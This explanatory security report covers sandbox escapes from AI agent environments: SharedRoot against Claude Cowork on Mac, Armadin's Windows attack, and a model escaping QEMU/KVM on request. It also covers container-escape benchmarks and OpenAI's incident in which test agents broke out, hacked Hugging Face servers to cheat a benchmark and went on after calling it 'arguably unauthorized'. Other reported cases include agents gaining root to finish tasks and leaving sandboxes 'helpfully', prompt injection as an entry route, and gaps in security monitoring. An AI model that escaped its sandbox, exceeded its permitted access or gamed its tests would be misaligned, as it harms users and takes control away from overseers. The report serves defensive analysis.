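Researchers at Accomplish AI connected a folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent the agent one short message. The Next Web quotes Oren Yomtov, the company's principal security researcher, as saying that the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, not just in that folder, and that no permission prompt appeared.

The agent's code first had to become root in the guest, which it did through pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), the Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user corrupt the kernel's cached copies of files. According to SOCRadar, a security company, a helper program with higher privileges in the guest then ran the altered data, which gave the code root access.

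The guest had a writable share of the host's entire file system, provided through VirtioFS, a common way to give a Linux guest access to host folders. Only root in the guest was supposed to use the share. Once the agent's code was root, it could open the Mac's files without exploiting any other flaw, either in Apple's hypervisor or in macOS. SharedRoot therefore combined a guest kernel flaw with the design mistake of exposing the host's files to root in the guest.

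Through the share, the code could reach whatever the logged-in Mac user could. That included SSH keys, which let the user log in to other computers, and credentials for cloud accounts. An attacker who copied them could use them to attack those computers and accounts. With write access, an attacker could also alter settings files that the user's software relies on.

Claude Cowork probably could not reach files that the logged-in user has no permission to open, such as another user's private documents, although 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* suggests that every file on the computer was accessible.

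Cowork's permission rules cover the file tools that run on the host. Code in the VM reaches files through the shares instead, so it didn't trigger a permission prompt.

According to SOCRadar, SharedRoot worked only if the user ran Cowork locally, the guest's kernel was vulnerable, the code could reach the kernel features involved, and the share was writable. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by attackers. The evidence that it works is a successful test on the researchers' own Mac, in which they wrote the message to the agent themselves. An attacker without access to the user's session would first have to get hostile instructions or code to the agent, for example through prompt injection or a malicious download.

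#### How many people were exposed

Accomplish AI said about 500,000 macOS users were running local Cowork sessions. Techzine reports this figure as the researchers' estimate of how many people were potentially vulnerable. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, states the same number as fact.

Accomplish AI is an outside company, and Anthropic is in a better position to know how many people ran Cowork locally. Even if Accomplish AI's estimate is right, it counts everyone whose computer had the weakness, whether or not they lost files.

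### How Anthropic's description and the finding could both be true

In May, Anthropic wrote that only the connected folder and Claude's settings were visible inside the virtual machine. In July, Accomplish AI found the computer's whole file system there. Both statements could describe the same virtual machine, viewed from different user accounts.

Suppose the hypervisor shares the Mac's whole file system with the guest, but only root in the guest can open that share. A root program then makes the connected folder available to the account that runs the agent's code. That code can see the invoices but no other host files, while root can see the whole share. Anthropic's statement would then be true of the agent's ordinary account but not of the guest as a whole.

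A developer might choose this arrangement for convenience. If the user connects a second folder during a task, the program in the guest can make it available without any change to what the hypervisor shares. However, the hypervisor no longer limits which of the user's files the guest can open. The guest's kernel sets that limit instead, by keeping ordinary accounts away from the share, so a flaw in the kernel can remove it.

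In its May account, Anthropic described the hypervisor and the channel between host and guest as limiting the possible damage from Cowork to the connected folder. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, the hypervisor kept the guest's memory and processes separate from the Mac's, but it did not confine the guest to the connected folder, and that limit failed once the guest's kernel was compromised.

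The sharing may also have changed between versions. Anthropic made the statement while describing Cowork's first design, and it had since moved the agent loop and the tool servers. But it wrote that the move had little effect on security because the VM still enforced the file controls. A company reading that account in June would have had no reason to think that one flaw in the guest's kernel could expose an employee's cloud credentials.

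After earlier incidents, Anthropic advised developers to be wary of components they build themselves, because in its own products the standard hypervisors and filters had held while its custom proxy failed. SharedRoot partly fits that lesson, since Apple's hypervisor held and the wide share was a choice particular to Cowork. But the Linux kernel, which is among the most standard and heavily tested software, also failed.

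### Not a zero-day, and not a flaw in the Mac's kernel

TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* and SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* both called the kernel flaw a zero-day. Both articles state that the flaw was fixed in mid-June, which contradicts the label. The kernel project had published the CVE 37 days before Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot.

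The guest that the researchers tested did not yet have the fix. This is patch lag, the delay between the publication of a fix and its installation. How long the fix had been available to Anthropic depends on which kernel the guest used. On Windows, the guest is a version of Ubuntu, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). If the Mac's guest also used an Ubuntu kernel, Ubuntu was responsible for part of the delay, though Anthropic could have disabled the faulty module in the meantime.

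The kernel flaw in SharedRoot was in Linux. macOS has a different kernel, so updating it would have given no protection. Coverage that mentions a kernel flaw and a Mac together can also give readers the impression that the Mac's kernel was at fault, but The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* correctly describes a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, combined with a writable share of the host's files.

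9to5Mac repeated a statement that the 500,000 users were affected before the flaw was "patched", but also warned that some remained vulnerable. The Next Web reported that Anthropic issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed unless they secured the VM themselves.

### What would have stopped the chain

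By Accomplish AI's account, any one of four safeguards would have been enough. TechRadar lists them.

- **Turn off unprivileged user namespaces.** This Linux feature gives an ordinary user a private view of the system in which that user has some of root's powers. Container tools find it useful, but it also lets ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that are otherwise reserved for root. Without it, the agent's code could not have reached the faulty feature.
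- **Tighten the system-call filter.** A filter that refuses everything except a list of approved calls would have blocked the requests that the attack needed.
- **Stop the kernel from loading unused modules on request.** The flaw was in an optional module. If the guest had refused to load it, the faulty code would never have run.
- **Narrow the share.** If the guest had received only the connected folders, root in the guest would have found none of the user's other files there.

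The first three safeguards keep the agent's code from becoming root through this flaw. They are worth having, but they may not stop another flaw that doesn't need the same features. For example, turning off user namespaces would not have stopped Copy Fail.

Narrowing the share would help against those flaws too. As Accomplish AI put it, "even a full guest-root has nothing to land on". The researchers suggested making the share read-only if Anthropic could not narrow it. That would be a weaker fix, because code in the guest could no longer change the user's files but could still read them, and an attacker who can read a key can use it. The user would then depend on the outbound filter to keep the key from leaving, and in Cowork the guest enforces that filter.

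The researchers also recommended locking down Cowork's root program in the guest so that it would not run files that an ordinary session account could corrupt. This would remove one way to gain root access through corrupted files.

Most of these steps change the guest VM that Anthropic builds or the shares that its application sets up, though The Next Web presents them as steps for users who keep running Cowork locally. A security engineer might be able to make these changes, but Anthropic chose a VM because the typical Cowork user would not understand a shell command.

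### Armadin's way into the VM

On 1 July, Armadin published an attack that starts on the user's computer, where SharedRoot ends. The attacker already has malicious code running in Windows and wants to get into Cowork's VM. SharedRoot needs only code that the agent runs inside the VM as part of its ordinary work.

On Windows, a background service on the host passes requests to the VM, but only from programs that carry Anthropic's digital signature. According to SiliconANGLE, Armadin's researchers got their own code to run inside one of those trusted programs, and the service then accepted its requests. The service checked which program sent a request but not whether the request was allowed. Armadin could run commands as root in the guest and switch off the outbound filter. Neither step required a kernel flaw, so a new guest kernel would not have prevented them.

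The researchers demonstrated the attack by sending the VM's password file to an outside server. That file belongs to the Linux guest and does not contain the user's Windows password. The attack broke out of the inner sandbox that Cowork puts around each session inside the VM, and it bypassed the network restrictions. It did not let code escape from the guest to the host, though the phrase "full sandbox escape" in SiliconANGLE's headline might suggest that it did.

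An attacker in this position can already open the user's files, so root in the guest adds less than it does in SharedRoot. Anthropic rejected the report because the attack requires code on the host. But the attacker could still interfere with other sessions, because the service relied on each program to stay within its own. A company's security software also cannot inspect what happens inside the VM, as Anthropic acknowledges. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Armadin objects more broadly that local VMs used to be a tool for developers, and Cowork puts them on the computers of people who have no technical reason to run them.

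The direct fix would be for the service to check each request, including which guest account it names and whether it changes the network rules. Armadin recommends that companies that don't need Cowork uninstall Claude Desktop, the application that contains it, because this also removes the service. Companies that need Cowork can limit which programs may run on their computers.

NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes a related weakness in Cowork on the Mac. Before starting the VM, Claude Desktop checked that the file containing the guest's system was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. Malicious code running under the user's account could therefore change the guest's system. The entry confirms the flaw in versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0. Verifying the file's contents each time the VM starts would fix this kind of flaw. As with Armadin's finding,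 the attacker must first have code running on the host, and that code can normally open the user's files without going through the VM.

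## Can AI agents find and use these flaws by themselves?

Security researchers devised the attacks on Cowork. In August 2026, an AI agent did similar work with little human help, escaping from an ordinary Linux VM twice. The second escape relied mostly on flaws that nobody had reported before. A researcher had told the agent to escape, so the result is evidence of what such an agent can do, but not of whether one would try to escape during ordinary work.

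### An ordinary virtual machine

Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Artem Dinaburg, whom CyberInsider names as the tester, challenged it to escape a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own Debian 12 computer, the kind of VM he would normally use as a sandbox. He told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and would win by reading a specific file on the host. It was allowed to do anything inside the VM.

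The agent worked for hours at a time, reading source code and research papers and abandoning approaches that failed. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer by hand when the agent froze it. After each result, he updated the software and let the agent try again. He also ran the agent against Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software.

| What the agent faced | Flaws it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
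| QEMU/KVM, with a kernel that lacked a recent fix | Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host crashed after about an hour |
| QEMU/KVM, with every Debian 12 update installed | Two libslirp flaws with published fixes that Debian 12 lacked | Escape |
| The newest QEMU and libslirp, with Debian's own kernel | Three unknown flaws, and one with a published fix that Debian's kernel lacked | Escape, after about 12 hours |
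| Firecracker | Linux kernel flaws with published fixes | The host crashed, but the agent did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from QEMU/KVM, but the first attempt ended in a crash. The agent had written its own exploit for Januscape, and Dinaburg is sure it would have worked after some revision. He updated the kernel before the agent produced a working version.

The second attempt succeeded because Dinaburg's copy of libslirp lacked fixes that had already been released. The agent worked out by itself that the two flaws were much more useful together. Dinaburg had not known what libslirp was or that his copy was out of date, and most people who run a local VM would be in the same position.

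For the third attempt, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and left out the QEMU features he did not need. The agent then combined one flaw in QEMU, one in libslirp and two in KVM. Kernel developers had already fixed one of the KVM flaws without recognizing it as a security problem, so the fix had not reached Debian's kernel. Even this escape relied partly on patch lag. Dinaburg does not report a run against the newest kernel. Both KVM flaws involved shadow page tables, as Januscape did, so turning off nested virtualization might have prevented the escape.

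Ordinary precautions blocked some routes. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the VM had no display. It also found a known flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts which files a program may open, stopped the service from opening the file the agent needed. The agent moved on to other flaws each time.

The test has limits that matter for anyone applying it to a desktop agent:

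- Dinaburg tested one model on one computer and did not measure how often it would succeed if he repeated the test.
- Debian 12 is an older version that receives some fixes late or not at all.
- He had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to take advantage of this, but the method was too unreliable, so the setting does not explain the successful escapes.
- The agent started on the host and connected to the VM from there. Dinaburg chose this because he expected the VM to crash, and he accepted that it gave the agent a chance to cheat. It may also have made it easier for the agent to learn about the host than it would be for code confined to the VM.
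- He restarted the computer after every crash. An office worker whose laptop kept freezing might well stop the task.

Cowork's later design also keeps the agent loop on the host and runs only the code in the VM, so starting the agent on the host is fairly close to normal use. Telling the agent to escape is a bigger departure.

### Tests with containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests container escapes more systematically, using SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Four of its 18 tasks concern orchestration software, eight the container runtime and six the kernel. The researchers deliberately planted a known type of weakness in each task. The agent usually has root in the container. The researchers tell it to escape, but not which weakness to look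 for, and it succeeds only if it reads a file outside the container.

Every container runs inside a hardened VM, an arrangement UK AISI calls a sandbox within a sandbox. An agent that escapes the container is still in that VM.

The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task. The first models, tested for the March 2026 release, could use 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Newer models, tested soon afterwards, could use 100 million.

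| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

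The last four percentages are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 attempts per model. These percentages overstate the progress between generations, because the newer models had a token limit 40 times as high and success generally rose with the limit. Even so, Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent had broken it while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash outside a test would attract attention and end the agent's access.

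Marchand and colleagues group the results by difficulty. The easiest tasks, which would take a security professional less than half an hour, mostly involve careless settings, such as a writable host folder. The large models in the first round solved these reliably. On medium-difficulty tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No first-round model succeeded on the two hardest levels. The harder tasks include exploiting flaws in the kernel and in runc.

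In another version of the test, the researchers told the agent what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had enough tokens. This suggests that finding the flaw is a large part of the work for some models. A published CVE gives an attacker's agent the same kind of hint, which makes patch lag more dangerous.

A low score does not always mean that a model lacked the ability. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. But some of the gap may reflect reluctance, because GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and, in 92% of its failures, stopped working before it ran out of tokens.

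These percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent could escape a VM, because it would also have to get past the hypervisor. Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes from the test and used a VM to contain the models. They also planted every weakness, so the results do not show how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container.

During development, some models discovered that the VM around the containers still accepted its default login details, and they used these to reach the file without exploiting the container. The researchers then closed that route. A stronger hypervisor does not prevent this kind of design mistake.

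### Newer models and harder targets

There is less evidence about hypervisors from before August. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in a hypervisor that companies use in production. The flaw let a hostile guest write outside its own memory, into that of a host process. The hypervisor was written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents such errors, but the flaw was in a part that handles memory directly. The flaw was easy to turn into a crash, but Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working escape.

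On 7 April, the day Carlini and colleagues published, Amazon announced a similar flaw in Firecracker. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host. Firecracker has had serious flaws despite its small size. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* credits Anthropic, but no specific model, with the discovery and lists versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 as unaffected. This may not be the flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe, because they said that one had no fix yet.

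Trail of Bits used a model from the GPT-5.6 generation, and OpenAI released a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's general-purpose model. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's ability did not extend to fully hardened targets. The three successes described in the report involve a database, a browser component and a phone, so they provide no direct evidence about VMs.

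OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger results in expert-led tests. Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to root. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help. For a desktop agent, the operating-system result matters more than the browser one. If Astra can do this to a guest's kernel, a sandbox cannot rely on preventing the agent's code from gaining root in the guest, even with every published fix installed.

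### What agents do when nobody tells them to escape

The best-documented case of agents breaking out without being told to is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit flawed software, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service inside OpenAI's network.

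From 8 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. Using leaked login details and further flaws, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but left one another messages in Artifactory.

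In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents got out through a network service that their sandbox was allowed to use, not through a VM escape, so a stronger hypervisor would not have closed that route. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, therefore focused on Artifactory. In it, OpenAI (2026) also mentioned that the agents had gained extra privileges inside its research environment, but gave few details.

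The technical report, published in August, describes two events more relevant to the flaws discussed here. On 9 July, two agents separately escaped their inner sandbox and became root in the surrounding VM, but did not escape the VM. On 19 July, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, agents adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362). They used it to escape a container through the shared kernel and become root on the machine running it. Nobody had told them to attempt this.

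The evidence for the 19 July escape comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

#### Why they did it

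OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden. According to OpenAI's summary, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then went back to looking for a solution.

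An office agent does not normally receive hacking tasks, but some of the earlier incidents began with ordinary work. In a training run on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. It found a way to become root on its machine and changed the time. An agent that sorts invoices could face a similar obstacle if it needs a library that the outbound filter blocks.

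Anthropic says Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox to finish a task, which fits this pattern. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions. It does not say how often this has happened or how strong the sandboxes were, so its remark shows little more than that the behaviour occurs.

#### How often it might happen in a product

The models in the OpenAI incident ran without the instructions and checks that customers' agents have. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with Codex's standard instructions and software cut this rate by more than 99%. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the incident.

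Training may help too. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra sometimes recognizes that it is in a test, which makes its good behaviour there harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In a product with millions of users, even a very low rate would produce a steady number of cases.

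An attacker could also plant a prompt injection, in an invoice for example, that tells the agent to look for a way out of its sandbox. This would work only if the agent obeyed the injection and agreed to do hacking work, and OpenAI reports progress in preventing both. In an internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. It also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

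Those refusals do not protect against an attacker who prepares the exploit elsewhere, perhaps with another model, and hides it in a library that the agent downloads. The agent then only has to run the library as part of its task. Better models therefore increase the danger to local sandboxes even if the agent inside is well behaved and not especially skilled.

### Does standard isolation software still hold?

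In May, Anthropic wrote that "the standard primitives held" across all its products, while its own additions had failed. By standard primitives it meant hypervisors, system-call filters and container software that attackers had been trying to break for years. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a June paper on experiments with self-spreading agents, similarly called the KVM hypervisor "the clear choice" for confining an agent with root in its VM, partly because major cloud providers use it to separate customers who do not trust one another.

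Two months later, Trail of Bits warned against assuming that an ordinary VM would contain a sufficiently capable agent. The agent got through both QEMU and KVM, which are among the most standard isolation software.

Anthropic described which parts had failed in its own products up to May. Attackers usually take the easiest route, and those products offered easier ones than a hypervisor flaw, so the record is weak evidence of how well the hypervisors would withstand a determined attempt. Dinaburg, by contrast, gave his agent many hours to work on a VM with no obvious design mistakes, which left the isolation software as the main target.

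Anthropic's products relied on gVisor and on Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. Dinaburg tested none of these, so his result does not automatically apply to Cowork on a Mac. It does weaken the argument that long use makes such software safe, because skilled attackers have studied QEMU and KVM for years and an agent still found new flaws in them within half a day.

"Standard" also covers products of very different sizes. The June paper notes that cloud providers usually replace QEMU with smaller programs that imitate far fewer devices, so KVM's good reputation in the cloud comes partly from configurations that Dinaburg's VM did not have. Firecracker, the only such program in his test, was the one the agent failed to escape. Dinaburg thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time, and the crashes came from flaws in the Linux kernel, which Firecracker also depends on. Like the cloud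 providers, OpenAI chose a smaller design after the Hugging Face incident, requiring a microVM for all workloads in the affected research environment.

Anthropic's advice to prefer mature software over homemade controls still holds after the August test, because nothing in the test suggests that a new, little-tested hypervisor would do better. But the test does undercut the assumption that an agent cannot get past the hypervisor. Designers now have to consider what an escaped agent would find on the host, which is usually a lot when the host is a user's own computer.

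Defenders can run the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Dinaburg reported the new QEMU and libslirp flaws to their developers. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but they are less sure about the next few years because finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. When they wrote in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

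## Why does running an agent on the user's own machine expose more than running it in the cloud?

If an agent's code escapes its sandbox, the damage depends largely on the machine it reaches. A user's own computer holds that person's documents, keys and logged-in accounts. A cloud server has none of these unless the user has put them there, but it may also run other customers' sandboxes. Running an agent locally therefore usually exposes each user to more harm, and more people have to install fixes, although an escape in the cloud can affect more users at once.

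### What lies next to the sandbox

In a simple example of cloud execution, Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Code that escaped the container could not open the user's tax returns, because they are not on the server. Before the launch, Anthropic worked mainly on ordinary server security, such as network settings and logins between internal services, to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other. The drawback is that Claude cannot use the user's folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

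On a laptop, escaped code can often open nearly everything the user can, including data stored by the agent itself. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide to the version of Claude for government agencies, the desktop application does not encrypt the conversations it stores and relies on the computer's disk encryption. Disk encryption protects files if the laptop is stolen while switched off, but not from a program that opens them while the user is logged in. On Windows and Linux, the application also leaves the login details for some plugins unencrypted.

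The browser is another valuable target, because it stores the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. In Cowork, the agent can use those logins without escaping its VM. Borah (2026), who works for a company that sells security products for agents, writes in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that Cowork's browser integration runs outside the VM, in the user's own Chrome browser with their cookies. He adds that Anthropic blocks banking sites by default but not healthcare portals, cloud consoles or password managers.

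Cowork can also control the screen directly, a feature Anthropic calls computer use. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* advises particular caution with it, because Claude clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to its other tools. A successful prompt injection during computer use could reach any program the user has open, and a stronger hypervisor would not prevent this.

### More ways in and out

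An office agent needs many connections to the user's computer, and each one is a possible route for an attack. When a user connects a folder to Cowork, the sandbox gets the entire folder, including any files the user has forgotten about. Files attached one at a time are safer, because the sandbox can read them but not change them.

Other connections bypass the sandbox. In the government version, the desktop application contacts outside services such as Microsoft 365 directly from the user's device. Local tool servers run as ordinary programs under the user's account, and so do hooks, which are commands that start automatically at certain points in a session.

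The VM's files are exposed too, since they sit on the user's disk. Claude Desktop did not check the guest's contents (CVE-2026-7574), so malicious software on a Mac could alter the guest. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* adds that the attacker's code would run again each time the VM started. A cloud service can build a new sandbox for every session from an image that the user's other programs cannot access.

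Moving the code to a server removes these routes only if the agent no longer needs the user's computer. A cloud agent that has to edit local files still needs a connection to that computer.

### Many kinds of computer, and few administrators

A cloud provider can choose one kind of server and one kernel version and test every fix on that combination, but the maker of a desktop agent has to support a range of computers that its customers own. According to Anthropic's *Installation and setup*, Cowork runs on macOS 14 or later with Apple or Intel processors, and on Windows 10 or 11 with Intel-compatible or Arm processors. Anthropic advises companies to test one device of each hardware model before they install Cowork widely, because some models may not support it.

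These differences can change the sandbox itself. The government version of Claude has a software development mode, Code, that runs directly on the computer instead of in the VM. On a Mac, the operating system restricts Code's shell commands by default. Linux needs two extra packages for the same protection, and if either is missing, the commands can run with no sandbox. Windows has no such sandbox for Code. Employees with the same product and company settings could therefore have different levels of protection, depending on their computers.

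People often manage their own laptops and may know little about security. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. An office worker who cannot read the commands will struggle to tell when to interrupt.

Expert users can also weaken a local sandbox. In Claude Code, they can exempt particular commands from the sandbox or let sandboxed commands change more files. "The sandbox limits Claude, not a user who chooses to loosen it," Anthropic writes. A cloud customer cannot normally weaken or strengthen the provider's kernel or hypervisor. Company-managed laptops fall in between, since administrators can restrict folders, network destinations and tool servers for everyone.

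### Who patches what

A local agent depends on fixes from several suppliers, and no single update installs them all.

| Software | Who supplies the fix | Who installs it on a laptop | Who installs it in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's kernel | The agent's vendor, which builds Linux fixes into its guest image | The vendor's automatic updates, or a company's administrators | The cloud provider |
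| Hypervisor and host's kernel | Apple or Microsoft | The user or an administrator, by updating macOS or Windows | The cloud provider |
| Desktop application | The agent's vendor | The vendor's automatic updates, or a company's administrators | The same people, if the cloud agent connects to the laptop |
| Local tool servers, browsers and editors | The developer of each program | The user, an administrator or the program's own updates | Not part of the cloud sandbox |

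This division explains how a fully updated Mac can run a vulnerable guest. Apple provides the software that starts and runs a VM, but its developer documentation for *VZLinuxBootLoader* shows that the application specifies the Linux kernel file. A macOS update can replace the hypervisor and the Mac's own kernel but leaves the application's Linux kernel unchanged, so it could not have supplied the fix that was missing in SharedRoot.

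Cowork downloads its guest system from Anthropic's server when a session starts. Application updates often change the guest, and the VM then cannot start until the application has downloaded the new one. By default, the application also downloads its own updates and installs them when it next restarts. If it has not restarted after 72 hours, it restarts itself once the user has been inactive for 10 minutes. Administrators can shorten the 72-hour wait to an hour.

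This means a repaired guest should reach most active laptops within days of its release. Anthropic still needs time to build that guest, though, and it releases new versions gradually. Unused laptops receive no updates. Companies can also turn off automatic updates and distribute new versions themselves, which they have to do if their computers have no internet connection. Anthropic offers them an installer that includes the VM, so the guest's kernel is only as new as the last installer the company distributed.

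In the cloud, the provider controls the host, the hypervisor and the guest, and can replace all three without waiting for a user to restart anything. But if the provider is slow to do so, customers have to wait, and they usually can't check whether the provider has made the change.

### What endpoint security software cannot monitor

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It records which programs start, which files they change and which network addresses they contact, and it can stop a program that behaves like malware. It gets much of this information from the host's operating system.

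Programs in a VM use the guest's kernel, so the host's kernel has no record of which programs started there or what each did. The EDR software can detect that the hypervisor is running and that files in a shared folder are changing, but not which guest program is changing them. Anthropic writes that Cowork is "an opaque hypervisor process" to EDR software.

EDR software can still monitor the parts of Cowork that run on the host, including the agent loop and the local tool servers, but it sometimes interferes with them. Anthropic warns that rules that block programs by location can stop Cowork sessions from starting even though the desktop application opens normally.

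Microsoft makes the operating system, the hypervisor and the security software, but it has only partly solved the same problem in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux in a VM on Windows. Its security product, Defender for Endpoint, needs a plug-in to collect file, process and network events from inside that VM. According to Microsoft, the plug-in does not provide antimalware protection or response commands for the Linux system, and it does not work on computers with Arm processors.

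#### Logs in place of live inspection

Cowork can send records of its activity to a company's own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists what these records contain:

- each prompt from the user
- each tool call, with the tool's name, how long it took and whether it succeeded
- the folders that the user connected
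- whether a person approved an action or Cowork carried it out under existing permissions.

Current versions leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless an administrator turns them on. Those details include commands and the paths of files that Claude read or changed. Only Team and Enterprise customers can use the feature, and Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters a destination.

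These logs have improved. In May, Anthropic conceded that administrators could collect them only after the fact, but its current documentation describes a real-time stream. Borah wrote in July that the Compliance API, Anthropic's separate service for audit records, did not cover Cowork, but it now does.

The logs are still a poor substitute for EDR software because they record what the agent asked its tools to do. If the invoice agent installs a library that contains malicious code, the log can show the install command, but the events that Anthropic lists do not include everything the library then does inside the guest. A company could recognize a suspicious command and still miss a harmful program that an ordinary command started.

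A company's EDR software can't monitor an agent running in the cloud either, because it has no access to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic therefore tells companies that rely on EDR to consider this gap before they adopt Cowork, whether it runs locally or in the cloud. The provider can monitor its own servers, but the customer has to trust it to notice and report an attack.

### An illustrative comparison

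Patching speed and shared servers both affect the risk. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and developers publish a fix for a flaw in its sandbox. In one case, everyone runs the agent on a laptop and the flaw has a half-life of 7 days, meaning that half of the laptops still unpatched receive the fix every 7 days. In the other, the agent runs on 20 servers with 50 users each, and the half-life is one day.

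If the half-life is h days, the share of machines still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h). Adding up that share over time gives the average exposure of one machine:

average exposed days = h / ln 2

Here, ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so the average is about 1.44 times the half-life.

| | 1,000 laptops | 20 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 7 days | 1 day |
| Average exposure per machine | 10.1 days | 1.44 days |
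| Users per machine | 1 | 50 |
| Total exposure | 10,100 user-days | About 1,440 user-days |
| Users that one escape can reach | 1 | Up to 50 |

The laptops have seven times as many exposed user-days, entirely because their half-life is seven times as long. If 100 users shared each of 10 servers, the cloud total would still be 1,440 user-days, but one escape could reach 100 people.

#### How the attacks arrive

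User-days are a fair measure of risk if every exposed machine is equally likely to suffer an escape on a given day. In that case, there would be about seven times as many victims among the laptop users.

But hostile code often arrives with a user's work, such as in a malicious invoice or library. A server with 50 users then receives 50 times as many attempts as a laptop, and each success may reach all 50 users. If escapes are rare, the expected number of victims is proportional to 10,100 for the laptops and about 72,000 for the servers, which is about seven times as many. To match the laptops, the servers would need a half-life of less than three and a half hours.

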